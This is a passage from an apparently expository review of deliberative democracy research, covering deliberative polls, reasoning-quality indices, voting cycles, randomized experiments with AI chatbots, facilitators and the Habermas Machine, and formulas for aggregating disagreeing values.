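| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
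| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Invest heavily in renewable energy (a "Green New Deal") | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 |

Both parties became more welcoming to refugees, but Republicans moved much further, and the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Both parties became less supportive of the bonds for newborns. On renewable energy, the gap between the parties widened slightly. The comparison group hardly changed its ratings, so ordinary changes of mind or that month's news cannot explain shifts of this size.

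Deliberators who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of that movement was inevitable, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. But Fishkin and colleagues found that these deliberators moved significantly more than people in the comparison group who also started at the ends of the scale and so had the same limit.

Ten months later, most of the change in policy views had disappeared. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the deliberators' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and had risen back to 4.01 by the following July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the group that had not deliberated, the deliberators showed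 no clear long-term effect on their policy views.

The researchers reply that a consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that participants had since gone home to a bitter election campaign. This defense is fair if officials are about to make a decision, but less reassuring if they want a policy that the same people would still endorse a year later.

In October 2020, the deliberators' voting intentions favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, since the deliberators followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. But from the start, the deliberators were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the comparison group, and included slightly fewer Republicans.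 To allow for such differences, the researchers built a statistical model of how people in the comparison group intended to vote and applied it to the deliberators. The model underestimated their support for Biden, mainly among those with moderately liberal views, so the measured differences do not seem to explain the whole gap.

### What the surveys measure

The questions about the 47 proposals measured people's stances. The survey also asked how warmly people felt toward each party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Neither kind of question measured how people rank values such as freedom, equality and security, so we can't tell from these results whether stances moved more than values.

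Deliberative polls often measure policy attitudes rather than values. For example, Fishkin counted significant changes on 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes in nine national polls, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) tried to get closer to values. They took 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls had significantly changed their views, and judged which values each statement reflected. Participants had tended to move toward cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions.

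The strongest of these shifts were on statements of fact. Deliberation may therefore have changed participants' beliefs about the world more than their principles, much as Kenter's Deliberative Value Formation model would predict. Because the researchers left out statements on which opinion had not changed, their study can't show how often values change compared with stances or beliefs.

Polls about AI have also focused on stances and beliefs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 poll in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Afterward, more people in every country thought that AI had a positive impact, rising from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than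 11 points in both of those countries.

In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) ran a poll on using AI in decisions about refugee placement, welfare-to-work programs and parole, with a comparison group. Participants became more supportive as they learned about these uses.

Such a change need not involve values. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were wary of letting AI agents carry out high-risk medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the user had to give final approval. Someone could oppose the first arrangement and accept the second out of the same concern for safety.

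### Information, reflection and discussion

A deliberative poll combines reading, listening to experts, thinking and talking, so the overall change in attitudes over the weekend does not show which of these caused it. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied this question in a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which left ample room for private reflection, than during the formal discussion.

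This fits Goodin's theory that much deliberation happens inside each person's head. However, the information phase came first, so jurors who had already changed their minds may have had little room to change them further. Jurors also learn together and can talk between sessions, so the information phase was probably not purely solitary. With only 12 jurors, two or three could have accounted for much of the difference.

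An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, had a stronger design. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly split the participants in a deliberative poll in half. One half discussed whether towns should share tax revenue and then whether to expand the local airport, while the other half discussed the issues in reverse order. Partway through, the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had received the same invitation and preparation but had not yet discussed it.

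Discussion only slightly changed views about the airport, which was already a prominent local controversy. It had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had been thinking about. People presumably learn less from arguments they have already heard.

Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one as evidence that information alone changes little. "Information" meant something different in the jury study, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict this claim. In New Haven, it meant briefing materials that some people may barely have read, whereas the jurors spent part of a four-day event taking in evidence. The New Haven sessions also included conversations with experts, so the experiment can distinguish the effect of attending a session from that of preparing for it, but not the effect of talking from that of learning.

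### The Deliberative Reason Index

The size of a change in opinion does not show whether people reasoned well, because pressure to conform can also change opinions. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) propose a different test. Two people should agree on what to do to a similar extent as they agree on the considerations that bear on the decision. Their Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

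Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements cover values, beliefs and personal experience. In the Bloomfield Track jury, for example, one statement was about whether World Heritage areas should have any development, and another was about whether erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs. Participants then rank a few options, such as paving the track, leaving it as it is or closing it.

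For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations, r for how similarly the two people sorted the statements and q for how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means identical answers, and −1 means opposite ones. The pair is perfectly consistent if r and q are equal. On a graph of q against r, the pair's distance from the line of perfect consistency is |r − q| / √2.

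Imagine three jurors called Ann, Bill and Carla. Between the two surveys, only Ann changes her mind, and only about the options.

| Pair | Considerations (r) | Options before (q) | Gap before | Options after (q) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ann and Carla | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bill and Carla | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At first, Ann and Bill see the issue in much the same way but want opposite things. Perhaps both care most about the reefs, but Ann wants to close the road, while Bill wants to pave it because he has heard that this would stop the erosion. Once Ann accepts Bill's claim, their preferences match their shared concerns. The average gap falls from 0.57 to 0.17, and the average distance from the line falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The researchers use these distances to score each person and then the group. Higher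 scores mean more consistency, and a group whose answers followed a random pattern would score about 0.

The index does not depend on the direction in which people change their minds. Bill could have adopted Ann's view instead, and their gap would still have closed. They could also have kept their preferences but discovered that they disagreed about the reefs, which would have lowered r to match q. Two people who disagree about everything can be as consistent as two who agree about everything. Researchers can therefore use the index without deciding in advance that people should become greener, more moderate or more alike.

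The Bloomfield Track jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed much more on the considerations than on the options. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners, which had divided people who shared many concerns.

The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant at the 5% level. The average gain was about 0.11. Scores improved most where participants had first spent time building trust and agreeing on their own rules for discussion. In a Swedish study, a group that did this and also received mindfulness training improved from 0.43 to 0.67. A group that only heard a briefing on how to deliberate rose from 0.34 to 0.53, while a comparison group that did not deliberate fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In the only other forum with a comparison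 group, the deliberators gained 0.13 and the others gained 0.02.

A higher score does not prove that people's reasons led to their preferences. The students in Simon and colleagues' study changed what they said mattered to suit the job they were choosing, and if jurors did the same, those who favored the same option would come to agree on the considerations too. The Bloomfield Track results look more like the opposite, because the jurors already agreed on the considerations and their preferences moved to match. The index also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If Bill is wrong about erosion, he and Ann now have a consistent view based on a false belief.

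### How discussion can prevent voting cycles

Even when each person's ranking is perfectly consistent, the group may have no consistent ranking. Suppose three residents rank the options for the track like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Pave | Leave as is | Close |
| Eve | Leave as is | Close | Pave |
| Finn | Close | Pave | Leave as is |

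Dev and Finn prefer paving the track to leaving it as it is, and Dev and Eve prefer leaving it to closing it. If the group were consistent, it would prefer paving to closing, but Eve and Finn prefer closing to paving. The result is a voting cycle, in which each option loses to another by two votes to one. If the group votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner.

Discussion could break the cycle without making the residents agree. The options form a line from least road to most: close, leave as is, pave. A person's ranking is single-peaked along this line if they like the options less the further they lie from their favorite in either direction. Dev's and Eve's rankings are single-peaked, but Finn's is not, because the middle option is his last choice. He may believe that a crumbling dirt track harms the rainforest more than either a paved road or no road.

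If the others convince Finn that the dirt track does less damage than he thought, he might still rank closing the road first, followed by leaving it as is and then paving it. Leaving it as is would then beat each alternative by two votes to one, even though the three residents still have different first choices. In general, when an odd number of people all have single-peaked rankings along the same line, a cycle cannot occur, and the favorite of the person in the middle wins.

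List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested whether real discussions have this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Using data from several deliberative polls, they looked for the line along which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings. That share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement cannot explain the result.

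The New Haven experiment, which used random assignment, supports this finding. According to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized experiments, discussion made ordered, consistent preferences more likely, especially on revenue sharing. However, the participants who discussed the track may have taken their shared way of ordering the options from the briefing booklet. If the booklet had presented the track as a question of who pays instead of how much road to build, they might have ordered the options differently, and another option might have won.

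### Who attends, who moderates and who persuades

Organizers invite people at random, but those invited decide whether to come. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, the polling company surveyed about 16,000 people, a third of whom were interested in deliberating. Of the 3,974 it then invited, 39% took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education. They also drew the comparison group only from people who had expressed interest, which is better than comparing volunteers with everyone else.

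In the comparison group, 74% finished the study, because they only had to fill in another survey. People willing to give up a weekend may be more open to changing their minds, and weighting by age or education would not correct for that difference. A stricter test would compare everyone invited, including those who didn't turn up, with everyone in the comparison group.

People can also leave partway through. In one Australian forum on climate change, the most skeptical participants left once they realized they would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that the group's reasoning score improved after those participants left. If organizers calculate the score only for people who stay, they may credit deliberation with an improvement that came from losing the dissenters.

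Moderators are another possible source of bias. America in One Room instructed its moderators to bring out the arguments on each side without hinting at their own opinions, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This rules out heavy-handed steering, but people do not always notice when someone is influencing them. A better test would be to assign moderators at random and check whether some moderators' groups shifted more than others. Some online polls now use a software moderator, which treats every group alike but could repeat the same bias in all of them.

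The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection, based on what he calls the law of group polarization. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear more arguments for that side and want to keep the others' approval, so the group becomes more extreme. Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls weaken both causes, because random groups and balanced briefings supply arguments from each side, and private surveys remove the need to please anyone.

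The evidence mostly supports this reply. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. Groups did not routinely or strongly become more uniform or more extreme, or follow their dominant members. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* used the random make-up of groups discussing the US budget to measure how members influenced one another. People changed their views depending on whom they sat with, but not in the way Sunstein's law predicts.

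If participants persuade each other, the quality of their arguments should matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people expressed for a proposal during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted afterward. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but novel arguments did not strengthen it. This is a correlation, and articulate speakers may persuade others for different reasons, such as confidence or status. But a group merely following its majority would have no reason to respond more to better-justified statements.

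## Randomized experiments with AI in group deliberation

Deliberative polls prepare participants for discussion mainly by giving them something to read. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot would prepare them better. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to talk to the chatbot, do a written exercise or watch an irrelevant video. Participants then discussed a policy in groups of three. The results cover 1,173 people in 391 groups.

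### Seven minutes of preparation

Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting local police use live facial recognition in public, or making people work, study or volunteer to qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants read a short factual text about the policy and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.
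2. They spent seven minutes on the chatbot, the written exercise or the video.
3. They rated the policy again and said how well they understood it and the people who disagreed with them.
4. They discussed the policy for ten minutes in an anonymous text chat, with two people who had prepared in the same way. No AI took part.
5. They answered the questions from step 3 again.

The written exercise asked people what their view was and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason. The chatbot covered the same ground in replies of two or three sentences. Li and colleagues told it not to keep asking for more reasons supporting the user's view, and to ask how the policy would work in practice when that would help. It could raise one opposing consideration but not a series of them, because a series might make people defensive. They also told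 it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticize the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme. In the last two minutes, it was to help the user sum up.

One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who want government help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, the participant said they didn't know. Later they said that health is the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot asked how this fit with their principle, since people may need to be healthy before they can work, and the participant noticed that the reasoning seemed circular. In the group discussion, they said that the policy might unfairly hurt people with health problems, and their agreement with the requirement fell from 5 to 4. This resembles the correction that Rawls described, in which a person tests a principle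 against a case. Li and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

### Scoring the quality of a discussion

To compare the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and coauthors published in 2003 to judge political debate. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle disagreements by giving reasons and taking each other's reasons seriously. Each message receives a score on each of seven scales.

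| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: does not respond to others | 1: responds to what others said |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's own interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
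| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: says that they have value |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: offers a compromise on this policy |

A message that only states "I'm against it" gets about 3 points, because a neutral remark earns 1 on three of the scales. Someone who grants that cameras help find missing people, explains why constant scanning still threatens privacy and proposes requiring a warrant might get 10. This index measures only how people argue, so they can score well whatever they conclude, whereas the Deliberative Reason Index measures whether a group's preferences fit its considerations.

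A language model scored every message that dealt with the policy, and the researchers averaged the scores within each group. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and 0.19 points higher than groups that had done the written exercise (d = 0.27). The written exercise groups scored almost the same as the video groups (d = 0.05). Participants sent about seven messages each on the policy, so the chatbot's gain over the video is roughly equivalent to each person improving one of those messages by a point or two.

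The gain came mostly from the 303 groups that included both a supporter and an opponent of the policy. In these groups, the chatbot's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the video and 0.30 over writing. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the advantage was close to zero. This is plausible, because people have little chance to show respect for a counterargument if nobody makes one. But the estimate for the like-minded groups is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.32 points, which includes the 0.27-point gain in the divided groups. About three quarters of the like-minded groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic could also explain some of the difference.

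Li and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from better justifications, more effort to find agreement and more respect for counterarguments. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of their 21 comparisons on the separate scales was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. In that comparison, people who had used the chatbot justified their positions better than those who had done the written exercise.

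### What the scores leave uncertain

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions. The scoring instructions did not mention how a group had prepared, so the model could not score groups higher just because they had prepared with the chatbot. But if the chatbot led people to write in a style that the model rates highly, such as conceding a point before disagreeing, their scores would rise even if the discussion was no better in other ways.

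As a check, the researchers scored everything again with another Google model, and the two sets of group scores correlated at .88. They also had people score 108 messages. For the 89 messages that both the people and Gemma considered relevant, the total scores correlated at .70, but the scores for respect for groups correlated at only .05. The human scores support the total score as a rough measure, but they covered only 36 messages from each condition, too few to show whether people would also have rated the chatbot groups' discussions as better.

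It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from reflection and how much from arguments the chatbot supplied. In one conversation about facial recognition, the chatbot suggested that supporters might consider the quick identification of suspects worth the loss of privacy. The participant later told the group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but still opposed it. Acknowledging the other side earns points, and the chatbot had supplied part of the argument. People doing the written exercise had to think of opposing arguments themselves. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving another group a short list of opposing arguments to read before the discussion.

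Before the discussion, people who had done the written exercise held slightly more extreme stances than those who had watched the video, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3 (d = 0.14). This difference was gone after the discussion. The initial difference fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reasoning alone collect support for what they already think. The chatbot group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so we can't conclude that the chatbot prevented this effect.

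People who did the writing exercise also felt they understood the policy less well than those who had watched the video (d = −0.20). The exercise included an instruction to list what they did not know, and 41.7% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the chatbot. Feeling less knowledgeable did not make the writers more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio found the same when they asked people to explain policies.

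### When people changed their minds

A chatbot that improves discussion might also push people toward a different opinion, so Li and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the policy at each stage.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between support, neutral and opposition before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
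| Average movement before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video had nothing to do with the policy, so the 17.4% who changed their rating after watching it were probably wavering, much like the people who gave different answers about the same two kidney patients. The chatbot's own contribution is therefore closer to 13 percentage points than to 30. (The paper's effect sizes for the average movement before the discussion, 0.25 over writing and 0.18 over the video, do not fit these averages and may be the wrong way round.)

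By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from where they started. The chatbot made the change happen earlier but did not increase it. During the discussion, people who had used the chatbot moved 0.55 points on average, compared with 0.70 for those who had watched the video.

The movements at the two stages add up to more than the overall movement because the discussion reversed some people's earlier changes. Someone who drops from 5 to 4 while talking to the chatbot and returns to 5 in the discussion has moved two points in total but ends where they began. For the chatbot group, the two stages add up to 0.97 points, while the overall movement was 0.73.

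Li and colleagues take the equal overall movement as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. Their comparison of directions is stronger evidence, because groups could move equally far in different directions. On average, people moved about a third of a point toward opposing facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement and hardly moved on broadcasting, and the direction did not depend on how they had prepared. These findings apply to three policies and to a chatbot with strict instructions. They are less reassuring for consultations in which people talk only to a chatbot, because there is no later discussion in which everyone else could catch up.

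In groups without opposing views, the average extremity of people's stances rose during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39 on the scale from 0 to 3, but in divided groups it barely changed, from 1.92 to 1.96. Mercier and Sperber predict this pattern, and it supports the practice of mixing people at random in deliberative polls.

All of these measurements concern stances. The Medicaid participant who lowered their rating still described contributing to society as the general idea behind the policy, so they may have changed only their view of what the policy would do. The scale closest to measuring values records whether people appeal to a group's interests or to the common good. Scores on it hardly differed across the three conditions, but the human raters' scores correlated only weakly with the model's (.31). We can't tell from the experiment whether anyone ranked privacy or safety differently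 afterward.

### The Habermas Machine

In an earlier and better-known series of experiments, people did not talk to each other at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that collects each person's opinion privately and writes a statement for the whole group. They named it the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A typical round took about 15 minutes:

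1. Five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the drafts that do best.
4. The five people rank the selected statements themselves, and their votes decide which one wins.
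5. Each person writes a criticism of the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again.
6. Everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write the group statement. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, though they had some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The comparison also left out the round of criticism. The result shows that the system could, in seconds, do a difficult writing task slightly better than motivated amateurs.

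The criticisms seem to have improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements did not use the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that did not.

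Views also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and would score 60 if one person joined the majority. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

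Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading others' opinions was therefore not enough to produce the convergence. The group statement did not have to come from an AI, however, since convergence was similar in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

A mediator that seeks broad approval could neglect the minority. On average, 29% of a group's members were on the minority side, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, the majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

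Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. They found no sign that the statements' leanings explained these shifts. But everyone used the machine, so we don't know whether they would have shifted after only writing about the questions and reading each other's answers.

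### Common ground or agreeable wording

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* also reports that in about two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But they said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, while others may have felt the machine put their existing view into better words. The statement may also have been vague enough for nearly anyone to accept.

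*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) focuses on this last possibility. It argues that the experiments cannot distinguish people who reached common ground through reasoning from people who were shown a wording they could all tolerate. For example, a group divided over the voting age might endorse a statement that young people deserve a say and that voters need maturity, while the two sides still disagree about which matters more.

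The criticism applies best to the endorsements. Participants also rated their own positions on the original question before and after the rounds, and those ratings converged, so wording alone can't explain all the results. But people might move toward a statement because it is presented as the group's view. *The Deliberative Deficit* recommends testing for this with a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index, which should rise if participants worked through their differences, but not necessarily if they only accepted a wording.

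Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine named after him that maximizes approval may conflict with his theory. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that choosing the training data, what to maximize and how to combine opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues answer the general worry about consensus by saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defense, but it makes a high endorsement rate harder to interpret.

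*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the extra weight for minority opinions is an average over many groups, so the minority in any particular group may not receive it. The paper proposes a voting rule that would guarantee minorities some influence on the statement.

### AI that joins or runs the discussion

An AI facilitator takes part in a live conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine deals with each person separately. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied 879 people who decided in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. Each group had five minutes to discuss three charities, then repeated the task with different ones. In the larger of two experiments, each group did the task once without AI, once with a facilitator that summarized the discussion, and once with a facilitator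 that watched for problems such as agreeing too early.

The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. The most common reason participants gave was that the AI made the discussion more inclusive, though neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. The facilitators also shifted the share of money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. These shifts come from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so their exact size needs confirmation. If the shifts are real, participants couldn't have detected them from how the process felt, because they trusted it more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result.

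Parisi and colleagues gave everyone a reason to agree, since groups with more agreement had more influence over the final donations. That incentive and the five-minute limit may have left a facilitator little room to help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports better results on a task with a correct answer. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. A facilitator can help with such a task by getting members to share what they know. This may help less when people disagree about which charity matters most, because they may already know the same facts.

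*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's online deliberation platform, which runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. The platform manages a queue of speakers, limits how long each person can talk and privately encourages quiet members to contribute. It can also suggest the arguments in the briefing materials that the group has discussed least. It does not summarize opinions, check facts or prompt the group to agree. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, including those in the 2023 poll on chatbots.

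*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet online with a human moderator, or use this software. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, and that an audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the result under more difficult technical conditions.

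These trials support using software for routine moderation, which would make deliberative polls much cheaper. They don't show that moderation is unimportant, because the software follows the same rules Stanford gives its human moderators. The similar shifts may also come mainly from what the three settings had in common, such as the topic and the arguments. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, acknowledge that it can't reproduce the conversations people have over meals and coffee.

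### Accepting a decision one opposed

Even after a good discussion, some people will not get what they want, and political scientists call their willingness to accept the outcome as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested two ways of increasing it among 181 American workers. An AI interviewed some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. About a week later, some participants explored a map of other people's predicted opinions, where they could read about each person's background and hear recordings from that person's interview.

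All participants voted on three proposals and then saw a decision that went against them. Those who had explored the map trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how they came about, by 0.77. They also reported learning much more about the topics (0.93) and were somewhat more likely to say that their stance had shifted (0.32). Yet their support for the policies had not changed measurably (0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.28), so only asking people whether they had changed their minds would have given the wrong impression.

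The interview also made people feel that they had learned about the topic (0.47), although it consisted only of questions. They may have meant that they had worked out what they thought. People who had done the interview felt more heard (0.51), but the map raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, much less than it did for people who had not been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and so minded more when they lost. The comparison is not fully random, because the researchers invited interviewees back for the second stage and recruited new people as the comparison group.

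Participants' increased trust is troubling because the researchers had arranged the outcome in advance. They chose which profiles appeared on the map to make each decision look like the majority's will, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. A dishonest government could use the same kind of display, so organizers can't treat greater trust as evidence that a process deserves it.

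### The case for and against AI mediation

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the Habermas Machine's designers, makes the case for the system. It starts from what Fishkin calls a trilemma, in which a democracy usually has to sacrifice one of three goals: wide participation, equal influence or careful thought. Elections involve little deliberation, for example, and citizens' assemblies include few people. An AI mediator could in principle read thousands of opinions. Its designers could also openly choose the rule for combining those opinions and adjust it, for instance to give minorities more weight.

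The argument about openness is only partly convincing. Anyone can inspect the voting rule, but a language model predicts the votes that select the drafts, and a fair rule can't correct the error if the model gets some people's opinions wrong. The designers accept that such a system would need continual monitoring. The claim about scale is untested, since the experiments used groups of about five. Everyone in a small group can check whether the statement reflects what they wrote and criticize it if it doesn't, but with thousands of participants, one person's criticism would be unlikely to change the statement.

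Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, also favor using AI, but only to prompt reflection, summarize contributions and keep discussions civil, without making judgments for people. They warn that language models tend to flatter users, lean toward Western values and leave minority opinions out of summaries, and that people may come to rely on them too much. The chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment stays within the role they propose. The Habermas Machine is harder to classify because it writes the group's position but leaves the members to criticize it and vote.

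Enríquez and colleagues also argue against judging these systems by whether people like them, since users may prefer agreement to being challenged. The experiments support this argument. Parisi and colleagues' participants preferred facilitators that did not make participation more equal, and Fulay and colleagues' participants trusted decisions that nobody had really made. Organizers need to check separately what people conclude, who speaks and whether the AI influenced the result.

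Satisfaction scores also exclude people who chose not to take part. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, and expected it to be of lower quality. The people who liked the AI facilitators had signed up for an online study and tried them. A city that replaced its human moderators with AI might get good ratings from participants while losing residents who distrust AI, and those residents' values would be missing from the result.

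## Calculations and field trials: combining values when people still disagree

Some disagreements persist however much people reflect and discuss. If one resident still ranks safety first and another ranks freedom first, their government must nevertheless write one set of lockdown rules. It can calculate a compromise from everyone's rankings or ask residents to judge which of the competing values is wiser to act on.

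### Calculating a compromise

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) use numbers for how strongly each person prefers one value to another, from 0 to 1, and for how far each person thinks an action promotes or harms a value, from −1 to 1. They combine each set separately by looking for the numbers closest to everyone's own.

"Closest" can mean several things. If person i gives a value the weight xᵢ, the method chooses the consensus weight c that makes this distance as small as possible:

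(Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − c|^p)^(1/p)

Here wᵢ is the person's influence, which is normally the same for everyone, and p is a number that expresses an ethical principle. When p is 1, only the total distance matters, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian principle. As p rises, large distances count for more. When p is infinite, only the largest distance counts, which they call the egalitarian principle.

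Suppose three people give safety weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Rule | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average (p = 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Smallest possible largest distance (p = ∞) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The first rule picks the middle person's weight, so it leans toward the majority. The consensus would still be 0.2 if the third person had said 0.3 instead of 0.9. The last rule picks the point halfway between the two extremes, so it protects whoever is furthest from the consensus.

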